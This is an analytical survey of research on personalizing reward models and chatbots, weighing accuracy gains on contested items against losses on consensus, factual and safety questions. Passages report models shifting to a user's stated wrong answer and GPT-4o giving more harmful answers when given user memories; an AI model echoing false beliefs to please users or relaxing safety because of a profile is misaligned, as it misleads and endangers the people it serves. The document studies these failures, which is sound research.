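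He and colleagues also say that a rater's own examples have no advantage over other raters' examples when only one is used, and a growing advantage as more are added, but this is true only for harmlessness, where the advantage rose from −0.2 to 4.1 points. For helpfulness, it was already 4.0 points with one example and barely changed.

Some evidence suggests that more data per person does not help. Across their datasets of rated texts, Lowmanstone and colleagues found no statistically significant positive association between the number of labels a rater gave and how well the algorithms predicted that rater's labels. But their analysis is correlational. People who label a lot may differ from those who label little, and some algorithms may learn mainly from other raters.

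A personalized model doesn't necessarily lose accuracy where people agree, even with 20 judgments per person. *The shape of individual differences in judgment* (Higashi, 2026) compared individual and population models on ten datasets of people judging faces, artworks, photographs and jokes. On the two face datasets where raters agreed most, the individual model's gain shrank to 0.01 or less but doesn't seem to have become a loss. The model describes each person with only four numbers, and it learns from thousands of other people how to infer them. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) likewise recommends many more shared parameters than personal ones, so that the model can adapt quickly to a new user.

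### The RewardBench test

Dong and colleagues looked for a personalization tax, their term for general abilities that a model loses when developers fit it to individuals. They started with a reward model that was already good at judging safety and reasoning, and fine-tuned it on individual users' choices. They then tested it on RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs in which one response is supposed to be better. They also report scores for a shared model that they fine-tuned on the combined choices of all users:

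| Training data | Model | Safety | Reasoning | Chat | Hard chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | starting model | 92% | 84% | 96% | 60% |
| Reddit TL;DR | individual | 93% | 84% | 97% | 62% |
| Reddit TL;DR | shared | 87% | 83% | 95% | 58% |
| PersonalLLM | individual | 88% | 83% | 94% | 55% |
| PersonalLLM | shared | 83% | 75% | 91% | 47% |
| P-SOUPS | individual | 82% | 77% | 76% | 58% |
| P-SOUPS | shared | 70% | 58% | 65% | 49% |

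The individual models lost no accuracy on TL;DR and 1 to 5 points on PersonalLLM. On P-SOUPS, they lost 20 points on chat, 10 on safety, 7 on reasoning and 2 on hard chat. The paper's abstract says personalization can introduce up to 20% safety misalignment, but the individual models' 20-point drop was in chat. Safety accuracy on P-SOUPS fell by 22 points for both the shared model and a model that received each user's ID but predicted their choices no better than chance.

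Dong and colleagues conclude that optimizing for individual preferences can damage a model's basic abilities. But their shared model, which serves as a control for this claim, scored lower than the individual models in all 12 comparisons. Fine-tuning on a narrow dataset can weaken any model's existing abilities, whether or not the training is personalized. The results are evidence that fine-tuning does this, but not that personalization makes it worse.

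The control has two weaknesses. The P-SOUPS raters follow opposed instructions, so their combined labels are close to arbitrary, and training on them may itself do damage. Dong and colleagues also don't say how many comparisons each model trained on in this test. If the shared model trained on every user's choices and each individual model on only one user's, the extra training could have caused more forgetting in the shared model. A better control would use the same number of comparisons, with consistent labels from a simulated user with typical tastes. If models for users with unusual tastes lost more accuracy than this control, personalization would be a plausible cause.

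Part of the 20-point drop in chat may reflect correct personalization. One of the six P-SOUPS users wants unfriendly answers, so a model that has learned this should reject some responses that RewardBench labels as better. Per-user scores would show whether this user's model accounts for much of the drop, but the paper reports only averages.

RewardBench's pairs also come from different sources than the users' choices, so a lower score may mean that the model generalizes poorly to new kinds of prompt. A model could do worse on RewardBench and still improve on the unanimous items in its own dataset. Dong and colleagues could check this directly with the unanimous half of TL;DR.

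He and colleagues come closer to measuring accuracy on both contested and consensus items, because they separate judgments that match the majority label from judgments that don't. But they don't report the unpersonalized judge's accuracy on each group, so we can't calculate what personalization gained on one and lost on the other. They find that the personalized judge departs from the majority label 12 to 15 points more often when the rater also departs from it, and they interpret this as a sign that the judge departs selectively. However, raters can depart from the majority only on disputed items, which are probably also harder for the judge, so some of the difference would appear even if the judge had no information about the rater.

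### Shrinking the user adjustment

The most direct way to reduce flips is to shrink each user's estimated adjustment toward zero, so that the model stays close to the shared score until it has strong evidence about the user. If true adjustments vary across users with standard deviation τ, the best multiplier is:

w = τ² / (τ² + s²)

With few choices, s is large, so w starts close to 0 and approaches 1 as choices accumulate. If τ and s are both 1, w is one half, which halves both the adjustment and its error. On a consensus item with a margin of 1, this lowers the flip rate from 15.9% to 2.3%.

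Shrinkage lowers accuracy for users who disagree with the majority. Suppose a user's true adjustment on a contested item is −1.5, so that the user prefers the less popular response by half a point. The model predicts this preference correctly 69% of the time without shrinkage, but only 31% of the time with it. For a user with an adjustment of −3, accuracy falls from 98% to 84%, so mild dissenters lose more than strong ones. Average accuracy still improves if adjustments follow a normal distribution, because no other rule that uses the same estimate then predicts better overall.

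Reward models usually apply shrinkage during training. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* writes each user's weights as a shared part plus a deviation, and penalizes the square of the deviation's effect on scores. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026), which adapts image generators to their users, does much the same by assuming that deviations follow a normal distribution around zero, and describes this as particularly useful when each user provides only a few comparisons. With plenty of data, shrinkage may hardly matter. For the known Community Alignment users, removing the penalty on deviations still left the effect of the personal adjustments indistinguishable from zero.

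Another approach is to limit what an adjustment can do. Higashi compared a model in which people can care more or less about a shared quality with one in which they can also reverse the usual preference, for example by preferring abstract art when most people prefer figurative art. On three of the face datasets, allowing reversals changed the accuracy measure by between −0.009 and +0.003. For artworks, it added 0.011 with 20 ratings per person and 0.021 with 100. Forbidding reversals therefore has little effect on accuracy where people agree on which direction is better, but lowers it more where they don't.

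Accuracy can drop sharply when users are strongly opposed. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* tested simulated users who held opposite preferences on 37% of the response pairs. With a single scoring direction, LoRe, which doesn't allow negative weights, scored 51%, while a model that allows them scored 89%. LoRe caught up once it had a second direction, because it could then represent each side separately.

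### Training with a generic user

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, use a mixed loss that counts every training comparison twice, once for the user who made the choice and once for a generic user, u₀. For a reward model, the loss on one comparison is:

loss = −α log P(chosen preferred to rejected | x, u) − (1 − α) log P(chosen preferred to rejected | x, u₀)

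The weight α is between 0 and 1. At α = 1 the model trains only on personalized predictions, and lower values put more weight on predictions that ignore who the user is. Li and colleagues represent each known user as the generic user plus an offset. They suggest that the generic part can capture what users have in common on matters such as factuality and safety, but they did not measure this.

The mixed loss doesn't limit the size of the offsets. A flexible model could fit the generic user well and still give someone with only five recorded choices a large, noisy offset, so the loss may not prevent flips on consensus items unless developers combine it with shrinkage. Its clearer benefit is a usable prediction for people the model has no data on.

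Li and colleagues measured how much the generic term reduces accuracy on contested items. They took ten raters from Reddit TL;DR and replaced their choices with simulated ones, so that seven always preferred the longer summary and three the shorter. Accuracy for these raters was 93.5% without the generic term (α = 1) and 91.0% with it (α = 0.5). It fell by about three points for the majority and one for the minority, so the generic term didn't hurt the minority more. Accuracy for new users was about 55% either way, but it fluctuated widely during training without the generic term. Since the raters split 7 to 3 on every pair, the experiment couldn't show any benefit on consensus items.

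The minority fared worse in tests by Dong and colleagues. Their mixed-loss model scored 57% for the PersonalLLM user who disagreed most with the majority, compared with 71% for a separate model trained on that user alone. The two models therefore differ in more than the loss. They didn't run the mixed-loss model on RewardBench, so we don't know whether it would have preserved more of the starting model's abilities.

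### Switching between shared and personalized scores

A single amount of shrinkage is a compromise because the ideal amount is small on contested items and nearly total on consensus items. A system could instead predict how much users will disagree about a pair and use the personalized score only when the predicted disagreement is high enough.

Whether this pays depends on how well the system can tell the items apart. Let c be the share of consensus items, g the personalized model's gain on contested items and l its loss on consensus items. Suppose the switch selects the personalized score on a fraction h of contested items and, by mistake, on a fraction f of consensus items. If the items it selects are typical of their stratum, then:

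gain over the shared model = (1 − c) × h × g − c × f × l

The switch beats the shared model when this is positive. It beats personalizing everything when the losses it avoids exceed the gains it misses:

c × (1 − f) × l > (1 − c) × (1 − h) × g

Take the earlier example, with a 10-point gain on contested items and a 2-point loss on consensus items, and a switch that is right about 80% of the items in each stratum. The gains over the shared model are:

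| Consensus share | Personalize everything | 80% accurate switch | Perfect switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | +4.0 | +3.8 | +5.0 |
| 70% | +1.6 | +2.1 | +3.0 |
| 90% | −0.8 | +0.4 | +1.0 |

When half of the items are contested, the imperfect switch does slightly worse than personalizing everything because it misses a fifth of the large gains. When 90% are consensus items, personalizing everything produces a loss, while the switch produces a small gain.

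The same reasoning gives a cut-off for each item. If the system thinks an item is contested with probability p, the personalized score is the better bet when p × g is greater than (1 − p) × l, or:

p > l / (g + l)

In the example, the cut-off is 2 ÷ 12, or about 17%, which is 100% minus the 83% break-even consensus share. A system that waited to personalize until an item was probably contested would needlessly give up gains. But if a mistake on a consensus item did five times as much harm as one on a contested item, l would count as 10 and the cut-off would rise to 50%.

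Predicting disagreement on a new pair is the hard part. The shared model's score gap predicts it poorly because the gap is often about as large on disputed pairs as on agreed ones. The language-model filter behind PersonalRewardBench matched its creators' own labels 83% of the time, which would be accurate enough in the example with 70% consensus items. But nobody has checked its decisions against several people's votes on the same pair. Developers could train a predictor on datasets with several raters per item, such as MultiPref, and test it on unseen pairs.

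Safety rules need a different kind of switch, because one based on predicted disagreement would personalize any pair that raters disagree on, even where a rule should apply. Raters did disagree on such a pair, about physically disciplining a pet. *One Adapts to Any* (2026), which proposes a method for adapting reward models to new users, suggests combining personalized rewards with a shared safety model that filters or constrains unsafe outputs whether or not users agree. This would make the system less accurate at predicting the choices of users who prefer unsafe answers, but a developer who has adopted the rule would accept that loss.

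## How user information changes answers to factual and safety questions

A reward model chooses between finished responses, but a chatbot has to write them, so accurate ranking doesn't guarantee good writing. *The Reward Model Selection Crisis* (2025) points out that tests of ranking accuracy use only finished responses, while a reward model that guides a chatbot word by word has to score unfinished text. Even the losses that Dong and colleagues found on RewardBench don't show whether a personalized chatbot would tell users anything false.

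Researchers can test whether user information changes a chatbot's factual answers by asking the same questions with and without it. They usually add text to the prompt, such as a stated preference, a profile or excerpts from earlier chats, rather than retrain the chatbot. The correct answers stay the same, so a fall in accuracy means that the added text made the chatbot's answers worse, though its personal content may not be the cause.

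### Adding a preference

*Benchmarking and Improving LLM Robustness for Personalized Generation* (Okite, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested fourteen language models on 7,208 multiple-choice questions about exam subjects, common sense and popular misconceptions, although GPT-4.1 answered only 3,000 of them. Each model answered the questions once with no user information and once with a user preference, such as a wish for concise answers or for historical context. The preference should change how the model explains its answer but not which answer it picks.

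The study's main measure is breakage, the share of questions a model got right without a preference that it then got wrong with one. Breakage was 5.0% for GPT-4.1, 5.6% for Llama-3.3-70B (the strongest open model in the test), and 26.3% for Mistral-7B.

These figures overstate the loss of accuracy, because breakage counts right answers that turn wrong but not wrong answers that turn right. The paper also reports how far the two sets of correct answers overlap, which is enough to work out the gains. For every 100 questions each model got right without a preference, the preference had roughly these effects:

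| Model | Right answers lost | Right answers gained | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 5.0 | 3.8 | −1.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5.6 | 4.7 | −0.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.8 | 16.0 | −0.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 11.5 | 5.0 | −6.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 26.3 | 12.7 | −13.6 |

For the two strongest models, the net loss is about one question in a hundred. Most of their breakage looks like ordinary instability, in which low-confidence answers change when the prompt changes. A second test supports this. Okite and colleagues gave Llama-3.3-70B five preferences unrelated to the question, including one about vegan skincare, and its breakage was 5.5%, almost the same as with a relevant preference.

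GPT-4o-mini and Mistral-7B became less accurate overall. Okite and colleagues conclude that larger models are more robust. This holds for the Llama and Gemma families, but Qwen3-32B had higher breakage than Qwen3-8B when neither model reasoned before answering.

### Adding a profile

A profile contains more personal detail than a preference, and most of it is irrelevant to a factual question. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models under four conditions: no user information, a profile, retrieved memories of earlier chats, and both. The profiles, written for the study, had ten attributes, including age, profession, health and emotional state. The memories were on related topics but didn't help answer the question.

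To measure accuracy, Wang and colleagues reworded questions from GSM8K (school mathematics), CSQA (common sense) and MMLU (exam subjects) to sound like something a user would ask. Adding a user profile lowered accuracy by up to 4.3%. This was the largest drop in nine comparisons (three models on three benchmarks), so the typical drop was smaller. They didn't test equally long text about something other than the user, so it's unclear whether the personal information or just the longer prompt caused the drop.

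Retrieved memories seemed to affect answers less than profiles did. With memories alone, answers from most models almost never included irrelevant personal details. But the system first used the question to determine whether to retrieve any memories, and it may have retrieved none for many factual questions.

### When the user's history resembles the question

The largest losses come from a test that makes the user's history especially misleading. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *When Personalization Misleads*, built PFQABench from the chat histories of 500 users. Each user has one personal question, which the chatbot can answer only from the history, and one factual question, which it should answer without using the history. The researchers chose factual questions on topics similar to those in the user's chats. For example, someone who had talked a lot about one director's films might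 get a question about a different director.

Three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters answered only 8.8% to 40.4% of the factual questions correctly when given the user's history. The tests covered four ways of supplying that history, such as retrieving relevant chats or summarizing them in a profile.

We can't tell from these scores alone how much the history lowered accuracy, because the main results don't include the same models without it. The questions require combining several facts, so small models might get many of them wrong even without the history. However, one of the paper's remedies, which mostly restores a model's internal state to what it would be without the history, raised accuracy to between 58.0% and 85.6%. This suggests that the models could answer most of the questions correctly without the history.

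The prompts probably caused part of the drop in accuracy. Three of the four told the model to answer "based on the relevant chat history", and the fourth told it to use a summary of that history. A model that follows this instruction on a trivia question will wrongly look for the answer in the chat history. A commercial chatbot that treats memories as optional background might lose much less accuracy. But the instruction can't explain the whole drop, because accuracy fell further as Sun and colleagues included more of the history.

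The researchers also simulated the effect of personalization on learning. Two small language models played students, and larger models taught them the answers to 100 questions the students had initially got wrong. Students with a personalized teacher were about 10.5 points less accurate afterward than those with an ordinary one. But the researchers told the ordinary teacher to explain the answer in detail, step by step, as if to a beginner, and told the personalized teacher to answer concisely from the chat history. The students might have learned less from a concise teacher even without personalization.

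### When the user states a wrong answer

*Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (Kelley and Riedl, 2026) found little sign that user profiles make models agree with false beliefs. The study gave nine models 499 philosophy questions and 500 law questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice benchmark. Each model answered first with no user information, then after the user had said, "I strongly believe the answer is", followed by a wrong option. In a third condition, the prompt also included a 100- to 150-word description of the user's background and personality.

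The stated opinion lowered accuracy by an average of 14 points in philosophy and 15 in law. Adding the description increased these drops to 15 and 16 points. Eight of the nine models in philosophy, and seven in law, were no more likely to agree with the user's wrong answer when they had the description. The one exception in law that Kelley and Riedl name, Mistral Small, agreed less often when it had the description (57.2% of cases) than when it did not (67.8%).

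A stated opinion therefore makes the model's answers less accurate with or without a profile. This doesn't contradict the other studies, because Kelley and Riedl never tested a profile without an opinion. Their comparison shows what a profile adds when the user has already suggested a wrong answer. That suggestion may have changed most of the answers that were uncertain, leaving fewer for the profile to change.

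Their models also had to reply with a single letter and no explanation, so a preference for brevity couldn't shorten written reasoning, and irrelevant details couldn't appear in it. This setup would miss harm that arises while a model works through an answer. It could also miss small effects. If a model agrees with the user about half the time, a difference of up to six points over 500 questions would not be statistically significant with the test they used.

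The same models did respond to profiles when the question had no agreed answer. In debates, a judge model rated the personalized reply as more open to the user's view than the ordinary reply in about 70% of comparisons. Kelley and Riedl also gave one model a description of Washington, DC about as long as a profile, and it had no such effect, so the personal content mattered. But when users asked for personal advice, the personalized reply was more accepting of the user's view of the problem in only 27% of comparisons.

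Wang and colleagues provide further evidence that a user's opinions matter more than their background. Some of their profiles contained a preference relevant to the question, and when they reversed it, 94.8% of the responses moved to the opposite side. The questions were about perspective rather than fact, but the result suggests that a view recorded in a profile can influence a chatbot much as one stated in the conversation does. A profile that records a user's false belief may therefore be riskier than one that records only age and profession. None of these studies tests the two kinds of profile separately on factual questions.

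An evaluator could ask each question under six conditions. The prompt would contain a user profile, an unrelated passage of the same length, or neither. In each case, the user would either state a wrong answer or state none. Letting the models explain their answers would show whether the harm arises in their reasoning.

### Irrelevant details in the answer

Researchers have proposed several ways user information could lead to errors. The simplest is that the model treats everything in its prompt as relevant. In one example from Wang and colleagues, a retired police officer asks how GDP differs from GNP. Claude Haiku 4.5 defines both correctly, then compares GDP to crime statistics because of the user's former job. In another, someone who has inherited money asks what liquidity means, and Gemini 2.5 Pro begins with condolences on the death of the user's grandparent.

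Irrelevant personal details are distracting, but a definition that includes them can still be right. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 12 when it had a user profile, on a scale where 100 means no unnecessary personal references. It was also one of the three models in the accuracy test, where no model's accuracy dropped by more than 4.3%. Irrelevant details are evidently far more common than the errors they cause.

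An error becomes more likely when the added user information changes how the model interprets the question. Okite and colleagues give the example of asking a model how many times a cat can die. Without a stated preference, the model treats the question as one about biology and answers that a cat can die only once. When it is told that the user likes context and background, it treats the question as one about folklore. It picks "A cat has nine lives" and illustrates the saying with a cat's narrow escapes, while noting that the phrase isn't a scientific fact.

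### Brevity and lost reasoning

A user's preference for short answers could make a language model less accurate. A model often solves a problem by writing out intermediate steps, each of which helps it produce the next. If it skips steps to keep the answer short, it may have to produce a result without the work needed to reach it. Okite and colleagues suggest this as a cause of errors on questions that require complex reasoning.

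Their results only partly support it. On the questions about popular misconceptions, preferences for clarity and concision caused the fewest errors, while preferences for context or examples caused more. Those questions are short and need little reasoning, so longer answers may give a model more chances to arrive at a misconception. On the exam questions, where brevity should do the most harm, no type of preference was consistently worse than the others.

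Missing reasoning steps may explain some of the errors of Mistral-7B, a weak model, but they don't seem to be a general cause of breakage. If they were, telling models to think step by step should fix it. That instruction reduced Mistral-7B's breakage from 26.3% to 17.6% but made almost no difference to Llama-3.1-8B or Llama-3.3-70B.

### Mixing user and factual information inside the model

Sun and colleagues propose a cause inside the model, which they call entanglement. Each layer of the model represents the prompt as a long list of numbers, which we can picture as a point in space. Adding a user's history to the prompt moves the point. If it moves partly in a direction that the model also uses to recall facts, the history interferes with recall and makes an answer connected to the user more likely than the true one.

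One test compared the model's internal representation of its answer with and without the user's history. The two representations differed more when the personalized answer was false than when it was true. But we would expect this whatever caused the false answers, because if the ordinary answer is usually right, a false personalized answer will differ from it in meaning more than a true one will.

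They also found that the history made the correct answer less probable mainly in the later layers. This helps locate the interference, but doesn't show that user information and facts share a direction. A model following the instruction to answer from the chat history might produce the same pattern.

A stronger test is to move the model's state along a supposed factual direction and see whether accuracy recovers. Sun and colleagues tried this as one of their remedies. Accuracy on factual questions rose by less than six points in 11 of 12 combinations of model and personalization method, and by 22 points in the other. Either they estimated the direction poorly or entanglement along a single direction isn't the main problem.

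### Steering the model away from the user's history

Their remedy, called steering, changes the model's internal state while it answers. A small classifier reads the state at one layer and estimates the probability, p, that the history is interfering with a factual answer. Hard steering removes the effect of the history at that layer whenever p is above a threshold. Soft steering adjusts the state by a variable amount:

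new state = old state + γ(p − 0.5)s

Here s points from the average state on personal questions toward the average state on factual ones, and γ sets the strength of the adjustment. When p is below one half, the adjustment moves the state toward the personal average. Mixed steering uses the soft adjustment below the threshold and removes the history's effect above it.

These are the results across the 12 combinations:

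| Steering | Accuracy on factual questions | Change in accuracy on personal questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.8% to 40.4% | |
| Soft | 17.6% to 43.6% | −1.2 to +1.2 points |
| Hard | 58.0% to 85.6% | −10.0 to −1.2 points |
| Mixed | 58.0% to 85.2% | −3.6 to 0 points |

Mixed steering recovers nearly as much factual accuracy as hard steering and preserves more personalization. It works like the switch between shared and personalized scores, except that it responds to interference with facts instead of predicted disagreement.

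PFQABench is an easy test of the switch, however. Sun and colleagues trained the classifier to distinguish factual questions where the user's history had led to a wrong answer from personal questions where it had helped. The factual questions are trivia and the personal ones are about the user's own life, so the classifier could do well just by recognizing the type of question. It might do much worse on a request that involves both, such as which of the user's favorite films won the most awards. The researchers also tuned the threshold separately for nearly every combination. The method works only for developers who can read and change a model's internal state.

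### Answering first and tailoring afterward

Pref-Aligner, from Okite and colleagues, uses only prompting. The model first answers the question without seeing the user's preference. It is then given the question, its answer and the preference, and edits the answer to suit the user. If the preference is irrelevant, the model should return the answer unchanged. The preference can't distort the original reasoning, but the edit can still introduce a mistake.

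Okite and colleagues measured both breakage and how often the model failed to follow the preference, in each case among questions it had answered correctly without one. In this table, "direct" means that the model saw the preference from the start:

| Model | Breakage, direct | Breakage, Pref-Aligner | Preference not followed, direct | Preference not followed, Pref-Aligner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
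| Llama-3.3-70B | 5.6% | 1.1% | 4.4% | 5.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 10.8% | 3.7% | 3.2% | 3.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.8% | 12.5% | 7.6% | 7.0% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 17.3% | 14.9% | 12.9% | 5.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 26.3% | 30.9% | 12.4% | 4.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 16.4% | 2.4% | 7.2% | 26.1% |
| Janus-7B | 21.9% | 5.2% | 19.5% | 87.4% |

The paper's main text presents the first four models and describes the improvement as consistent. The appendix results for the other three are much less favorable. Qwen3-8B and Janus-7B kept more of their correct answers but often failed to tailor them. Low breakage means little unless the model also follows the preference, because a model that returned every answer unedited would have no breakage.

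Mistral-7B followed preferences more often but lost more correct answers. Its breakage was still 30.9% when all the preferences were irrelevant and it should have left its answers unchanged, so the rewriting itself seems to cause the errors. Separating the two steps helps only if the model can edit an answer without changing its content. Llama-3.3-70B apparently can, since its breakage stayed at about 1% with both relevant and irrelevant preferences.

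Wang and colleagues tried a simpler method, asking the model to consider whether it needed the user's information before it answered. With both a profile and memories in the prompt, this raised Claude Haiku 4.5's score for avoiding unnecessary personal references from 15.6 to 91.0, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 21.5 to 81.0. It was less effective against one-sided answers that favored the user's views. Their results for this method don't include accuracy on factual questions, so we don't know whether it would recover the losses of up to 4.3%.

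### Safety and questions that need a personal answer

User information can also make a chatbot less safe. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) found in *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* that GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 14.5% of dangerous requests when it had no memories of the user, and to between 24.5% and 29.3% when it had harmless ones, depending on the memory system.

In an education study, user information had the opposite effect and raised safety scores. *CASTLE* (Jia, Lan and colleagues, 2026) contains 92,908 scenarios in Chinese and English in which a student asks a chatbot for help. Each student has a profile covering 14 attributes, such as age, emotional state and recent success or failure. Without the profile, average safety scores were mostly between 1.8 and 2.5 out of 5. When representative models were given the profile, their scores rose above 3 in several areas, including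 psychological health and academic integrity.

Part of this gain is built into the score, which averages how well the response detects risk, shows empathy and fits the student's profile. A chatbot that hasn't seen the profile can fit it only by luck. But a profile can also contain information that a safe answer requires. If a student asks how to study all night before an exam, a chatbot can't tell from the question alone whether the student is just behind on the reading or has barely slept for a week and is close to collapse.

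Both students should hear the same facts about what lack of sleep does to memory, but the second also needs advice to stop and get help. A question can have a shared factual answer and still need a personal response. Sometimes a detail about the user changes which answer is correct. Whether ibuprofen is safe for a headache depends on whether the person also takes blood thinners, and a chatbot that ignored this because the question looked factual would give dangerous advice.

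Switching personalization off for every factual question would be a mistake, and so would a test that counts every difference between two users' answers as an error. An evaluator could instead grade separately whether an answer's facts are right for that user and whether the answer suits them. Okite and colleagues grade answers on both accuracy and preference, although the user preferences in their test never change which answer is correct. PFQABench grades each question on only one of the two, so a chatbot could score perfectly without having to combine a fact with something it knows about the user.
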